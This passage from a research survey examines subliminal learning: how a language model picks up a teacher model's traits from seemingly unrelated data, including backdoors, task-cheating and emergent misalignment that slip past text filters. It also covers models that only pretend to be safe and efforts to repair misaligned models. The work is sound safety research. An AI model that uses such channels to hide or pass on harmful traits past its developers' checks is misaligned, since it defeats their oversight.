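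He also hoped that distilling into new weights could help with a model that only pretends to be safe, because the new model would learn the pretence without the behaviour behind it. That would require the target to reveal nothing about the hidden behaviour. A preliminary experiment by the same team gives reason to doubt this, because when they removed the unwanted material from the distillation text but left the teacher unchanged, the student still did well on that material. For example, a teacher that knows of two data centres can reveal both locations by giving each a high probability after a sentence that mentions only one. Removing the Korean text did work in the experiment with English and Korean, where the two kinds of text have little in common.

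### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated training data, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune the original model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

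Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a short version. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on the student's training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and the student's first step towards matching them is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

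d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or does not move if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step strengthens it too. The data can be about anything, as long as the teacher's outputs on it have changed.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for cats is 2a + b, and its output on number lists is a + b. One gradient step to increase the preference moves a teacher copy of the model to a = 2 and b = 1, which raises its preference to 5 and its output on number lists to 3. A student copy trained to match that output moves both weights equally, to 1.5. Its preference for cats rises to 4.5, although it trained only on number lists. In a model with a different starting point, the weights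 might have different effects. If the preference were a − b, the same training would leave it at 0.

The theorem covers only small changes and the student's first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% by chance.

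The student's updates and the direction that improves digit recognition were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive at 78% of the steps, and the effect accumulated. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. A developer therefore could not tell from the training loss whether the student was picking up the trait, and would need to know which trait to look for to use this remedy. A penalty for moving away from the original model early in training lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

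Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, a long run may not transfer everything. In the experiments in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a smaller share of the teacher's change reached the student when the teacher had moved far from the starting weights, because many different weight changes can then produce similar outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of meaningless outputs also limits what can pass through them.

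### Does the starting point have to be the same?

In early experiments, training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher usually failed to pass on the teacher's trait when the two came from different model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction called a steering vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. Another model represents the same idea by a different direction, so the numbers do not teach it the trait. A preference for an animal also failed to transfer when that animal's steering vector could not change the model's stated preference.

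Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. They ran many students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among those students:

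| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The teacher and student don't need to share a model, but sharing one makes a large difference when the student trains on numbers. It made no consistent difference in on-policy training on ordinary text. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

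Much of the on-policy effect is easier to explain than the effect with numbers. The teacher gives words such as "bear" a higher probability, and the student can copy this directly even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Some remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Transfer that does not depend on the trait's own words may therefore still be stronger when teacher and student are the same model, though the evidence for this is thin.

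Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on how many added weights LoRA trains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium number of added weights, but only to about 10% with a large number, and the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training every weight, but in a much smaller model. *ThinkSafe* trains with LoRA, while OPSA, from Fu and colleagues, trains every weight, so the risk may differ between them.

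### Harmful behaviour from harmless answers

A liking for wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of two harmful traits, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on tasks. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. They used models damaged in this way as teachers. The students were undamaged copies of the original model and trained on ordinary questions. Another model removed any harmful answers that the teachers had written. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

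| Model | Who wrote the training answers | Harmful answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | – | 83.3% |
| Student, fine-tuned on the answers | Teacher | 57.6% |
| Student, matching all token probabilities | Teacher | 71.5% |
| Student, on-policy | Student | 67.2% |

In the on-policy case, the teacher only gave the probability of each token the student had chosen. Filtering the student's answers as well did not change the result. The subject did affect it, and with mathematics problems the students gave harmful answers 25% to 32% of the time. When the training text was the problems' standard solutions and the misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities, the rate was still 21.8%.

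These results show a limit of filters like *ThinkSafe*'s, which can't detect a fault that isn't visible in the answers. In on-policy methods such as OPSA, the target is a set of probabilities, which a text filter doesn't examine.

### When the teacher is the same model

Self-generated safety data always comes from a teacher that shares the student's starting point, the condition under which subliminal learning is most reliable. But the teacher is usually a copy of the student, so at the start it has no faults that the student lacks. The more immediate danger is that existing faults survive. If the original model has a backdoor that the safety data never triggers, training on the model's own answers creates no pressure to remove it.

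New traits can come from the privileged context. Blank and colleagues' teacher was the original model with an instruction in its prompt, as in *ThinkSafe* and OPSA. The student learned the general shift that the instruction caused and showed it on questions unrelated to the training data. A safety instruction might similarly make the student warier of all requests, which could contribute to over-refusal, though nobody has tested this explanation. With a moving teacher, a fault that the student acquires during training also enters the teacher and can return to the student through harmless text.

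The theorem also applies to methods that use the frozen original model to protect other behaviour. Once the student has changed, the original is a nearby model with slightly different weights, so training the student to match it on harmless data pulls the student back towards those weights, and possibly towards the behaviour the developer is trying to remove. This may be one reason why adding the original model as an extra teacher brought back so much nudity in Sun and colleagues' image generator. Another possible reason is that nudity overlaps with ordinary pictures of people, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

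The same pull is useful when the earlier model is better. Askin and colleagues took student models that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned and trained them on ordinary questions with an aligned teacher. Harmful answers fell almost to the original model's level, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. A copy of the model saved before the narrow fine-tuning is therefore a good teacher for repairing the misaligned one.

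### Repair without a better teacher

A small student project in 2026 tried to repair a misaligned model without such a copy. The students first gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a single small LoRA adapter trained on bad medical advice. They then had the damaged model answer 1,024 medical questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for ten rounds. Nobody judged or selected the answers. The students changed only the sampling, making the choice among likely tokens more random and excluding the least likely ones.

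To make the effects easier to see, the students also multiplied the strength of some adapters. The table gives the share of 400 test answers that were harmful but coherent:

| Damage during self-training | Test | Before | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal strength | Adapter at five times its strength | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Normal strength, new adapter for the repair | Normal strength | 10.2% | 5.8% |
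| Normal strength, new adapter for the repair | Repair at 20 times its strength | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Five times normal strength, new adapter for the repair | Normal strength | 15.2% | 19.0% |

The proposed explanation is that self-training removes whatever sampling excludes from the training answers. When the damage is mild, harmful words are unlikely, so sampling excludes them. When the damage is severe, harmful words are likely enough to remain in the answers, and training on them reinforces the harm. This resembles the resampling that causes model collapse.

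The project is weak evidence. The students ran each condition once, on one model, with one automated judge. The first and last "before" figures come from mathematically equivalent models, both with the same damage at five times its strength, yet they differ by 2.3 points. That difference is more than half the size of the improvement in the first row and of the deterioration in the last. The fall to 0.5% is too large to be this kind of noise, but it required multiplying the repair by 20 after training, and the developer would have to find that setting by testing for harmful answers. The students also did not run a relearning test, so the harmful tendency may still be in the repaired model's weights.
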